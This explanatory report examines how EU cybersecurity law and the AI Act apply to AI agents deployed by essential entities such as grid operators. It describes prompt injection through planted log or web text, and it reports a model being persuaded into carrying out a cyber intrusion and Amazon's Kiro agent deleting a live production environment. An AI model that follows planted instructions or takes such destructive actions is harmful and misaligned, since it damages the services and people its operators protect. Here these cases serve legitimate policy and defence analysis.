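# How European cybersecurity law applies to AI agents deployed by essential entities

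## AI agents, essential entities and the three laws

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through other software, with little or no human approval of each step. Power companies, hospitals, banks and ministries in the European Union have begun to run agents inside the networks their services depend on. Three EU laws are relevant to the security of these agents. The *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), or NIS2, sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in critical sectors. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets cybersecurity rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, governs AI systems according to the risk of their use, and the models underlying them according to their capability.

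Legislators did not write any of the three laws with AI agents in mind. The legal duties of a power company that gives an agent unrestricted access to its servers therefore have to be inferred from general rules about organisations, products and AI systems.

### What an agent does, and why its tools matter

An electricity distributor, which runs the local lines between the high-voltage grid and people's homes, might use an AI agent in its IT operations. At three in the morning, a monitoring program alerts the agent that the server for customers' outage reports has stopped responding. The agent pulls the server's logs, infers that a process has run out of memory and restarts the service. When the server fails again ten minutes later, the agent searches the supplier's bulletins, finds an update that fixes the fault, installs it, restarts the server and closes the ticket. If the update had failed,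 the agent would have paged the on-call engineer. No one approved these steps individually, because an engineer had approved them all months earlier by giving the agent an account with the right to take them.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which maps the rules for companies that build agents, breaks this behaviour into five properties. An agent splits a goal into sub-tasks and puts them in order. It calls outside tools, such as databases and other programs' interfaces. It carries out intermediate steps without waiting for a person, changes things outside itself, and checks the results and adjusts its plan. Nannini and colleagues argue that calling outside tools separates an agent from a language model on its own. Autonomy comes in degrees, and the same product may need an engineer's confirmation for every restart at one company and for none at another.

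Most agents use a large language model to make inferences. Without tools, the worst that model can do at the distributor is give bad advice, which an engineer may or may not follow. With tools, a wrong inference at three in the morning can take down the outage line. An attacker who plants a sentence in a log file that the agent follows as an instruction (prompt injection) can do whatever the agent's account can do. The EU's NIS2 Directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, which covers a stopped server but not a wrong suggestion on a screen.

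Nannini and colleagues find the same pattern under the AI Act. Nearly all agents share one design, a language model that can call tools, yet an agent that screens job applications faces the Act's strictest requirements for permitted uses, while one that summarises meeting notes faces little more than a duty of transparency. In their account, an agent's legal obligations depend on the field it works in, the kind of outside actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect. They advise vendors to begin with a full inventory of what the agent does, which data it moves, which systems it connects to and which people it affects. That advice seems right for a distributor as well.

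Their table of agent types includes one very similar to the distributor's agent. It monitors system health, diagnoses faults, restarts, scales and patches services, and manages tickets. The table lists NIS2 for this type "if essential entity", the CRA "if managing products with digital elements", and the AI Act's high-risk rules if it works in critical infrastructure. This shorthand is useful but imprecise. NIS2 also binds "important" entities, which are supervised less strictly. The CRA applies to software because someone supplies it on the market, regardless of what the software manages. Working in critical infrastructure does not by itself make an agent high-risk, because the AI Act's entry for that field concerns safety components.

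The model still matters, because the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The European Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. These rules bind the company that developed the model and affect the distributor only indirectly.

### A word the laws leave undefined

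None of the three laws defines "agent". In NIS2's definitions, the word means a firm that acts on behalf of domain name registrars. None of the CRA's 51 definitions concerns AI agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, legislators deliberately left a definition of "agent" out of the AI Act and defined an AI system by function, so that they would not have to rewrite the text each time the technology changed.

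That definition, in Article 3(1), describes a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The distributor's agent meets every part of it. The agent runs with considerable autonomy, adjusts to the results of its own actions, and influences a virtual environment when it restarts a server. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from the help desk for the Act, also concludes that the Act covers agents. They are not a separate category, but the definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model are enough to cover them, so the rules for both apply.

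The European Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents preliminary, and a help-desk answer does not bind courts. Still, it would be hard to argue the opposite from the text. The other two laws can apply to agents without using the word. NIS2 covers any device that processes digital data automatically under a program, and the CRA covers software, which it defines as computer code in an electronic information system. The uncertainty is about how the rules work for agents once they apply.

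Official texts have started to mention AI agents. When the European Commission (2026) announced its guidelines on transparency, it named agents alongside chatbots as systems that interact with people. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It added a list of codes that inspection bodies use to show which kinds of AI they are competent to assess. The last code is for emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". The entry does not define the term or impose any duties. An agent built on a general-purpose model would seem to fit the preceding code, for generative AI, just as well.

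### An organisation, a product, a system

NIS2 regulates organisations. It is a directive, so it binds the member states and reaches companies through national laws. A distributor in Poland, for example, must comply with the Polish act. The directive sets a minimum level that states may exceed, so details differ between countries. Under NIS2, the agent is part of the network and information systems that the distributor uses and has no status of its own. The distributor must manage the risk it brings as it would the risk from any other software, remote connection or contractor's laptop.

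The CRA regulates products. A "product with digital elements" is hardware or software together with the remote data processing it needs in order to work, and most of the duties fall on its manufacturer. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. Importers and distributors also have duties, but "distributor" here means a reseller. The electricity distributor in the example is a customer, and the CRA puts no duties on customers. A manufacturer's duties begin with the product's design and continue through a support period, during which it must handle vulnerabilities. Some products, including medical devices, fall outside the CRA because they have their own rules, which matters to hospitals. A separate test is needed to decide whether a given agent is a product at all, especially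 when its vendor runs it as a cloud service.

The AI Act regulates AI systems and, separately, general-purpose AI models. Nannini and colleagues stress that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law has to deal with both the model and the agent. The model's developer is responsible for the model. The agent as a whole has a provider, who places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, and a deployer, who uses it professionally. Their obligations depend largely on whether the agent is high-risk, which for a grid company depends mainly on whether the agent serves as a safety component. Like the CRA, the Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state.

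### One agent, several roles

Each law has its own test, so several labels can apply at once. Suppose a software company builds the operations agent on a third company's language model and sells it under its own brand as a program that customers install.

The software company develops the product and markets it under its own name, so it is a manufacturer under the CRA. It also places an AI system on the market under that name, which makes it a provider under the AI Act. The company that makes the language model is the provider of a general-purpose model and must supply technical documentation, which the software company needs to understand the model's limits. The electricity distributor is an essential entity under NIS2 and a deployer under the AI Act, regardless of what the software company calls itself in the contract.

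The vendor may come under NIS2 as well. The directive's list of critical sectors includes cloud computing providers and managed service providers (companies that run other companies' IT). According to a recital in the CRA, NIS2 covers software offered as an online service when the provider is medium-sized or larger. A vendor that hosts the agent on its own servers could therefore have NIS2 duties for its network, while its customer, the grid company, has them for its own.

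Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes over as provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Nannini and colleagues see a dilemma for vendors of general-purpose agent platforms, who cannot know in advance what customers will connect to them. Such a vendor can rule out sensitive uses, by contract and by technical limits, or design for the strictest use it could reasonably foresee. The electricity distributor may itself become the provider if it buys an agent for office servers and then gives it a safety task in the control room.

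A distributor might build its own agent from open-source parts and a model accessed over the internet. It is then both provider and deployer under the AI Act, because it puts the system into service under its own name and uses it. It is probably not a manufacturer under the CRA, because it does not market the agent. Its position under NIS2 does not change.

### Which organisations are essential entities

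An organisation's status under NIS2 depends on what it does and how large it is. Annex I lists eleven "sectors of high criticality": energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT services for businesses, public administration and space. The entries are fairly precise. Electricity, for example, covers suppliers, producers, distribution and transmission system operators, market operators, and companies that run car charging points. Health covers hospitals and other healthcare providers, reference laboratories, drug researchers and certain manufacturers. Annex II covers other sectors, such as food, chemicals and postal services.

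The size thresholds come from a 2003 Commission recommendation on small and medium-sized companies. NIS2 generally excludes small companies, which have fewer than 50 staff and either turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. An Annex I organisation is essential if it exceeds the ceilings for a medium-sized company, meaning that it has either 250 or more staff or both turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Everything else in scope is an important entity, including large Annex II companies unless an exception applies to them.

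A distributor with 400 staff is essential, one with 120 staff and a turnover of €30 million is important, and a village utility with 20 staff and a turnover of €6 million is normally outside NIS2. Under the 2003 recommendation, a company normally cannot count as small or medium-sized if public bodies control a quarter or more of it. That clause does not apply under NIS2, so a small municipal utility does not count as large just because the town owns it.

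The exceptions mostly pull organisations upwards:

- Central government bodies are essential whatever their size, apart from carve-outs for fields such as defence and law enforcement.
- So are the companies that run top-level internet domains, providers of the domain name system, and "qualified" trust service providers, which issue things like legally recognised electronic signatures.
- Public telecoms networks and services are essential from medium size upwards.
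- Any organisation that a state has identified as critical under the EU's separate directive on the resilience of critical entities is essential.
- A state can name an individual organisation from either annex as essential because it is the only provider of a vital service in the country, because its failure could seriously affect public safety or health or set off wider disruption, or because of its particular importance to a region or sector.
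- A state may also carry over operators that it had identified under the first NIS Directive before 16 January 2023.

The village utility could still be covered through the fifth of these routes. States had until 17 April 2025 to list their essential and important entities, and they must review the lists at least every two years. A company that meets the size rule has its status whether or not it is listed, so absence from the list is little reassurance to a distributor.

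The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), put forward in January 2026, would amend NIS2 to raise the threshold for essential status. According to the law firm Freshfields, the amendments would create a class of "small mid-caps", which are companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These would generally count as important, which would move about 22,500 companies to lighter supervision, probably including the 400-person distributor. In October 2026 the Commission's overview, *EU cybersecurity policies*, still listed the amendments as a proposal, so the existing thresholds apply.

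### Banks and other financial firms

Banks, trading venues and clearing houses are listed in Annex I of NIS2, but their main cybersecurity duties come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which has applied since 17 January 2025. Under Article 4 of NIS2, a sector's own EU rules on risk management or incident reporting replace the matching parts of NIS2, along with the related supervision and enforcement provisions, if they are at least equivalent in effect. Article 4 does not name the laws that qualify. DORA also covers firms that NIS2 does not list, such as insurers.

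A bank that runs the same operations agent as the electricity distributor therefore follows DORA instead of NIS2 on risk management and incident reporting. DORA replaces only those rules, so the bank is still a deployer under the AI Act, and the agent's vendor is still a manufacturer and a provider. An outside company that falls under NIS2 but not DORA keeps its NIS2 duties even if all its customers are banks. Member states may exempt a small group of institutions from DORA, and NIS2 does not apply to them either.

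### When the duties apply

The laws start at different times, and the AI Omnibus moved some of the dates in July 2026.

| Date | Law | What applies from then |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | NIS2 | National laws carrying out the directive, which states had to adopt by 17 October 2024 |
| 17 January 2025 | DORA | Duties of financial firms, in place of the matching NIS2 duties |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Most of the Act, including powers of enforcement |
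| 11 September 2026 | CRA | Manufacturers' duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | High-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | CRA | The remaining duties, including secure design |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | High-risk duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |

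A directive binds companies only through national law, so in a country that missed the October 2024 deadline, the duties began when its own act took effect.

Before the AI Omnibus, the first group of high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026 and the second from August 2027. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. It also kept a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the duties start. These systems must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor could therefore launch an agent in the autumn of 2027 and keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements. This exemption may not last long if the vendor replaces the agent's underlying model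 every few months.

The order of the dates is awkward for customers. In December 2026, an electricity distributor in a country with a NIS2 law in force has to manage the risks of its agent. The company that sold the agent has to report severe incidents and exploited flaws under the CRA, but the CRA will not require secure design for another year.

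## Three views on whether the existing laws are enough

Officials, researchers and companies disagree about whether these laws are enough for an agent like the electricity distributor's. The European Commission holds that the laws already cover risks from AI, and that member states and companies now have to implement them. Some policy researchers think that an agent's autonomy creates risks the rules do not cover. Trade associations and companies object mainly to the number of laws that apply at once. These views can overlap, since a company can think the rules are complete and still object to filing the same report three times.

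### The case for implementing the laws that exist

The fullest official statement is the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026). The Commission writes that the AI Act, the CRA, NIS2 and DORA together form a solid framework that, "if implemented effectively, is robust to technological and threat developments". It describes NIS2 and DORA as a strong baseline against "all types of cybersecurity risks, including those related to AI".

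This approach is attractive because a duty to manage risk does not go out of date when the software changes. The distributor's duty covers its agent without anyone having to define "agent" first. A rule written specifically for the agents of 2026 might well be obsolete before every national parliament had acted on it. On this view, the real weakness is states' delay in writing NIS2 into national law. In July 2026, 21 months after the deadline, the Commission was still calling on states to do so urgently.

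The law firm Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* lists the AI Act, data protection law and the cybersecurity framework among the rules that already apply to agents. In October 2026, AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported that the EU insisted the AI Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of heavy fines or bans.

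The plan aims to promote the safe and responsible use of advanced AI, reinforce cybersecurity and resilience, and scale up Europe's own AI capabilities for cybersecurity. To improve resilience, the Commission wants essential entities to revise their risk management for more frequent and larger AI-powered attacks, install patches faster, and start using AI to find vulnerabilities. It also plans a "Grand Challenge", a competition to develop AI that helps security teams fix flaws, because AI now finds flaws faster than it helps to repair them. In effect the Commission is encouraging utilities to use something like the distributor's agent, which installs a fix at three in the morning, so it becomes more important that the Commission is right about the law.

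The European Commission's summary page, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a secure testing platform for sectors including energy, transport, health, finance and public administration. The platform is the plan's main practical offer to essential entities. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, are to develop it by the end of 2026. Operators would test AI in simulated copies of real networks, so that a mistake could not black out a real district. They would bring their own tools and access to models, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their testing methods. The platform does not check compliance with the AI Act. It is for cybersecurity tasks such as scanning for vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, so it may not be well suited to an agent that mainly restarts servers and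 closes tickets.

ENISA is also to issue guidance on using AI securely in cybersecurity operations, and ENISA (2026) published a paper on frontier AI in the same month as the plan. The description of agents given by its head, Juhan Lepassaar, suits the Commission's position. Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026) summarises his interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, which followed reports of AI systems breaking into companies and warnings at the United Nations that AI could escape human control. Lepassaar said that such accounts do not accurately describe agents, which are programs whose goals and operating limits are set by people. He said that problems arise when people allow agents too much freedom, overlook what a tool can do or make design mistakes, and that the loopholes agents exploit are overly flexible human instructions.

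Lepassaar was describing the technology, not the law. But if the damage begins with a loosely worded instruction and an account with broad permissions, it makes sense to regulate the organisation that issued both, as NIS2 already does.

The Commission's case is underdeveloped. It asserts in the plan's introduction that the framework is robust, but does not test that claim on a deployed agent. For prompt injection, it refers readers to the "relevant provisions of the AI Act". The Act's cybersecurity requirements for AI systems cover only high-risk ones, which an ordinary IT agent at a grid company probably is not, so protection would depend mostly on the general duties in NIS2. The Commission has also left itself room to change its approach. Its help desk for the AI Act says that the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, will consider new strategies for agents "if need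 be", and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

### The case that autonomy opens gaps

In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that Europe's problem is "not regulatory volume but regulatory fit". They say legislators wrote the rules for human operators and static software, whereas autonomous systems now work inside trusted networks at machine speed. The paper covers both agents that attackers use and agents that organisations deploy themselves, but the two call for different laws.

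Csernatoni and Pawlak's main example of how attackers use AI is an operation that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state persuaded the company's model, Claude, that it was doing legitimate security work. Claude then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the intrusion, from reconnaissance to extracting data, and completed months of skilled work in a few days. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that defenders cannot rely on the safety training developers give their models, because attackers can persuade a model to help them. They want closer oversight of who gets high-risk access to models, cloud computing and the other services such attacks need, and international limits on autonomous attacks against civilian infrastructure.

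A distributor faces this threat even if it has never bought an agent. Faster attacks make its duty to defend itself harder to meet, but it is not obvious that the duty fails to cover them. The argument that existing laws have gaps is stronger for agents that organisations run themselves.

There, Csernatoni and Pawlak write, the danger comes less from someone breaking in than from someone steering a trusted system in the wrong direction. It can also arise without an attacker. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a bug had led its Copilot assistant to summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite labels that companies had set up to prevent this. They also use the security researcher Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private information, take in material from outside and send information out. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page can get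 such an agent to fetch private files and transmit them. The distributor's agent already has the first two abilities, since it reads internal logs and suppliers' bulletins. Whether it can also send information out depends on how tightly its engineers have restricted its outgoing connections.

According to the paper, existing rules offer limited guidance on monitoring an agent in real time, restricting what it can do, or responding when its behaviour changes but stays within its permissions. Supply-chain rules concentrate on hardware and software components, yet a compromised plug-in or a poisoned database can change an agent's behaviour without anyone breaching the host system. Certification has a similar problem, because an agent that passes an assessment may behave less safely a month later, in another setting or with a new tool. Csernatoni and Pawlak therefore propose minimum runtime security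 requirements for agents in critical sectors, including logs of their actions and a way to suspend them. They also want targeted support for hospitals, municipalities and small infrastructure operators, which often have few technical staff to spare.

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance, has become more critical of the AI Act over time. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the organisation's earlier report, Staes-Polet says that everyone along the chain has responsibilities but that model providers bear particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources. The Carnegie paper also identifies a gap in the existing laws, but it argues that Europe puts too much weight on model developers and too little on the organisations that deploy agents.

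*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), which two of the organisation's researchers wrote with a law professor, goes further. It argues that the Act tacitly makes three assumptions that agents strain: that developers can draw a clear boundary around a system when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly among the companies involved. The paper opens with a trial in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found products that people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better at Anthropic, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. The failure built up over a long series of actions rather than coming from a single wrong answer, which is why the paper argues that the Act's measures of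 performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit agents poorly. It also argues that the Act's rules on human oversight are ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

They analyze misuse by malicious actors separately and find that the Act contains relatively little on it, while the code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive safeguards. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes a case that is more instructive for an essential entity. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, the running system that customers depend on.

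*Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that the AI Act "only partially addresses" the risks of agents. It is a policy brief for the European branch of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals. Its concerns about deployed agents are badly specified goals, which can lead an agent to take dangerous shortcuts or bypass its constraints, and interactions between agents. Its concerns about attackers include cyberattacks and impersonation. It recommends replacing static product regulation with continuous, dynamic oversight. Much of the brief covers matters that no cybersecurity law would settle, such as job losses and emotional dependence on AI companions.

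Faroldi (2026) argues in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that the Act's design is at fault because it assumes a defined purpose, a limited range of foreseeable misuse and a manageable spread of possible harms. The Commission's scientific and ethics advisory groups have moved some way toward this view. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from DG Humana, an institute concerned with technology and human dignity, reports that in November the groups jointly argued that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

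Most of this criticism concerns the AI Act, however, while the Commission's claim is about several laws working together. NIS2 could suit agents even if the AI Act does not. Csernatoni and Pawlak come closest to addressing the cybersecurity laws, because they also criticise the package of reforms that the Commission proposed in January 2026, but they do not go through NIS2's risk-management measures one by one. Not every difficulty is a gap in the law, either. Nannini and colleagues hold that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably already fails the AI Act's requirements. The remaining criticism is mostly about detail, because the distributor's general duty to manage risk is binding but does not specify how closely anyone has to watch the agent overnight.

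### The case against overlapping duties

Much of industry sees duplication as the main problem. *Digital omnibus* (2026), a position paper from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that represents over 45,000 businesses, responds to a bill of the same name. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, separately from the AI Omnibus, to simplify rules on data, privacy and incident reporting. The bill would create a single-entry point, a portal where companies could use one submission to report under several laws. DIGITALEUROPE welcomes the portal but says that it changes only how companies report, not what they must report or when.

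DIGITALEUROPE's main complaint is the number of reporting deadlines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives organisations 72 hours to report a data breach. Later laws set shorter deadlines for the first notice, with further reports to follow. NIS2, the CRA and the directive on critical entities require an early warning within 24 hours, and DORA gives financial firms four hours. The association argues that companies end up writing speculative updates when they should be containing the incident, while authorities receive reports too incomplete to act on.

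Its remedy has several parts:

- Most regimes would share a 72-hour deadline, and the clock would start only once a company has confirmed an incident. The AI Act's deadlines for serious incidents would stay as they are.
- All the laws would use one core template, with a few extra fields for particular sectors.
- The NIS2 idea of a "significant incident" would become the common threshold for reporting.
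- The portal would also take reports under the CRA and the AI Act, which the bill leaves out.
- A report under NIS2 would remove the need for an overlapping one under the CRA. The bill provides for this only in the opposite direction.

DIGITALEUROPE's complaint extends beyond reporting to the overlap between the CRA and the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but its maker still has to go through the AI Act's assessment procedure. DIGITALEUROPE wants compliance with either law to be enough. It also wants the CRA's main deadline pushed back by at least a year, to December 2028, because the technical standards are unlikely to be ready.

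In *Regulatory Simplification*, a post for the telecoms company Telefónica, Talayero makes a similar case under the slogan "report once, share many". Talayero worries that companies will have to send inconsistent notices to national and European bodies, and doubts that the portal will have enough staff. The Commission estimated that ENISA would need eight full-time employees to maintain the portal, which would have to run around the clock for 27 countries and in 24 languages. Talayero also points out that the proposal does not yet include reports of AI incidents.

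Neither text is about agents, but agents make the complaint easier to understand. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) warns that providers and deployers of agents face several overlapping frameworks, depending on what an agent does, where it operates and who uses it. If the distributor's agent follows an instruction planted in a log, shuts down the outage line and sends customers' addresses to a stranger, the distributor may have to report under both NIS2 and the GDPR. The agent's vendor would then have to work out whether it must report under the CRA.

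Businesses have an interest in lighter duties, and some of these requests, such as the later CRA deadline, would delay protection as well as paperwork. But the legal texts do contain the duplicated deadlines. A harder objection to answer is that if agents let attackers finish in hours what used to take weeks, a rough warning on the first day could be more useful to other utilities than a polished report on the third. Csernatoni and Pawlak want additional channels for reporting anomalous agent behaviour, which is nearly the opposite of what DIGITALEUROPE wants.

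### Where the views part

All sides agree that the distributor should control its agent, but they differ on what adequate control means. The Commission thinks it follows from ordinary risk management, which each company fits to its own circumstances. Csernatoni and Pawlak want fixed minimum requirements for what an agent may access, which actions need a person's approval and when someone must be able to stop it. A company that has given its agent a narrow account and reviews the logs every Monday might meet the Commission's standard but fall short of those minimum requirements.

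It is just as unsettled how much a grid company should have to foresee problems with its suppliers, and how much the law should demand of those suppliers directly. The distributor depends on the agent's vendor, the developer of the underlying model and whoever maintains the tools the agent calls, and it may have little influence over any of them. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. The Commission's plan calls for contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws access.

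The Commission relies on the CRA to make software secure before anyone buys it. That works for the distributor only if its agent counts as a product under the CRA, which is less clear when the vendor runs the agent on its own servers and sells access to it. If the agent is a product, the vendor must meet the CRA's design duties, and a vendor already covered by NIS2 must follow both sets of rules.

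An AI agent can also cause damage without an attack, as Kiro did when it deleted a live system. The distributor's agent could do the same by misreading a log and shutting down the wrong server. Views differ on when an agent's own mistake is an incident that companies should report to the authorities. Csernatoni and Pawlak want companies to report autonomous failures, while DIGITALEUROPE would reserve reports for confirmed incidents that cause severe disruption or substantial damage.

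If an event counts as a reportable incident, a privacy regulator, a cybersecurity team and an authority that supervises AI may each need different facts about it. The industry disputes whether they need separate reports on separate deadlines.

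## What risk management NIS2 requires for an agent

The European Commission believes that ordinary risk management is enough to control an agent, and the proof has to come from Article 21 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), the formal name of NIS2. The article lists ten kinds of measure that essential and important entities must have at a minimum. One concerns suppliers, and the other nine, which are described briefly, mainly concern the entity's own systems and staff. Access control is probably the most important of these for an agent, but it gets only three words, in a point that also covers personnel and asset management.

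### How much security is enough

Article 21 requires an "all-hazards approach", which means that the measures must protect systems from incidents whatever their cause. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which spells out the ten measures for digital infrastructure and IT service companies, gives theft, fire, flood and power failures as examples. It also lists system failures and human error alongside malicious acts. An electricity distributor analysing the risks of its agent must therefore consider the agent's own mistakes, such as shutting down the wrong server, as well as prompt injection. The duty covers such a mistake whether lawyers classify it as a system failure or as human error by the engineer who set the agent's goal.

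NIS2 defines risk as the size of a loss combined with the likelihood of the incident that causes it. Suppose the distributor's agent takes 200 actions a night and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong. That is one bad action every 50 nights, or about seven a year. The distributor can probably tolerate seven if the worst the agent can do is restart a healthy server, but it can't tolerate even one if the agent can delete the customer database. The distributor will seldom know the error rate precisely, and a new version of the model may change it suddenly. It has much more control over the worst possible loss, because it decides what the agent's account can access.

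The measures must also be proportionate to the entity's exposure to risk, its size, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their effect on society and the economy. Entities may take cost into account. Small entities can justify lighter measures, but may still need stronger ones where an incident could be severe. A regional water company with two IT staff need not monitor its agent around the clock from a staffed control centre, but its size would hardly excuse giving the agent unsupervised control of the chlorine pumps. Cost is a weak excuse for leaving an agent with broad access, since narrowing an account's permissions mostly takes an engineer's time.

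Entities must take into account the "state-of-the-art", which NIS2 does not define, and relevant European and international standards. The duty becomes stricter as practice improves, without any amendment to the law, so security arrangements for an agent that were defensible in early 2025 may not be now.

The guidance for agents is recent. Nannini and colleagues cite a top ten list of agent risks released in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses. The list places the remedy for misused tools outside the model, at the point where actions are carried out. They also report that ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on AI cybersecurity that covers prompt injection, reached its final draft in March 2026. In September the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, published guidelines that give each agent its own identity. None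 of these binds a distributor in Poland, and taking guidance into account does not mean having to follow it, but a distributor that ignored all three would need a good reason.

### Where the detail comes from

The implementing regulation, which never mentions AI, sets out the technical detail in an annex with 13 headings. The annex binds only certain companies, such as cloud, data centre and managed service providers, domain name services, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and trust service providers. The distributor does not have to follow it, but a company that hosts the distributor's agent may have to. The Commission can write similar rules for energy or any other sector.

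ENISA's non-binding guidance on the regulation, *Technical Implementation Guidance* (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025), explains each requirement and lists examples of evidence that a company could show its supervisor. Its chapter on risk management suggests giving higher priority to risks from emerging technology, such as AI systems that produce decisions nobody can explain. The guidance also recommends machine learning as a way to reduce false alarms in monitoring. Neither passage is much help with an AI system that has administrator rights.

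The guidance is still useful outside the sectors it addresses. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU ENISA guidelines on compliance with NIS 2 Directive published* (2025) and *ENISA Tehnicne smernice za izvajanje direktive NIS 2*, a notice from Slovenia's information security office (URSIV), both recommend it to essential and important entities more broadly.

For energy, health and most other sectors, the binding details come from national law. *NIS2 Update* (Kerr-Shaw, Werry and colleagues, 2025) warns that differences between countries add complexity. Belgium's cybersecurity centre publishes a graded set of controls called CyberFundamentals, and essential entities there can show that they comply by using either these controls or the international standard ISO 27001. Italy's cybersecurity agency issued baseline measures in April 2025, with a longer list for essential entities than for important ones.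 A distributor in another country can use the Commission's annex as a benchmark, because it gives the Commission's interpretation of the same ten measures, but its supervisor will apply the national rules.

### Risk analysis, incidents and continuity

Under the annex, a company must identify and document its risks, look for single points of failure and decide who is responsible for each countermeasure. It must review the results at least once a year and whenever its operations or risks change significantly. For an agent, a useful start is to list everything it reads that an outsider could have written. For example, anyone with a web browser can type a message into the distributor's outage form. The server records the message in a log, and the agent reads the log.

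According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority adopted a rule of thumb in February 2026 that an agent without human oversight should not combine handling untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and autonomous action that affects people. Willison's "lethal trifecta" instead concerned agents that could send data out. Under the Spanish rule, blocking the outgoing connections of the distributor's agent is not enough, because the agent also acts on servers that customers depend on.

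Incident handling under NIS2 includes prevention, detection and response, and the annex divides response into containment, eradication and recovery. To contain an incident, the distributor needs a way to revoke the agent's credentials, since telling the agent to stop may not work if it is following someone else's instructions. Eradication means finding the planted text and removing it from logs, documents and the agent's stored memory, because otherwise the agent will read it again after a restart. To recover, engineers have to reverse what the agent did, which requires a reliable record of its actions.

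The annex therefore matters most for its rules on logs. Where appropriate, companies must log all privileged access and everything that administrative accounts do. They must also protect the logs from unauthorised changes, so an agent should not be able to edit the record of its own actions. ENISA gives the example of an alarm that goes off when an account gains administrator rights twice or more within 24 hours. An agent that picks up extra rights for each task and drops them afterwards would set off this alarm every night, and the engineers would soon ignore it. Moulinos and Theocharidou note that thresholds depend on the environment, so the distributor can set separate ones for the agent.

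Continuity covers backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. An essential entity has to plan for losing its agent or the model behind it, which can happen suddenly, as it did for users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. The European Commission's annex requires at least partial redundancy in systems and in staff with the necessary authority and competence. The distributor therefore has to keep engineers who can still restart the outage server by hand, with accounts that let them do it and up-to-date instructions. A second agent from another vendor does not provide a backup if both use the same model. The distributor can switch to a different model, but has to test it beforehand because it may behave differently.

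Companies must also test their continuity plans, and the obvious test is to turn the agent off for a night. The annex requires them to store backup copies outside the system's own network, with access controls. An agent's account should not have access to both the live system and its backups, because an agent can delete a live production environment, as Amazon's Kiro did.

### Buying, changing and testing an agent

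For security-critical components, the annex requires a company to set security requirements before it buys, check that the delivered product meets them, and obtain a description of the hardware and software components and the settings needed for secure operation. For an agent, that description should list the model, its version and any plug-ins. A distributor that builds its own agent would need secure development rules covering the work from the first specification to testing.

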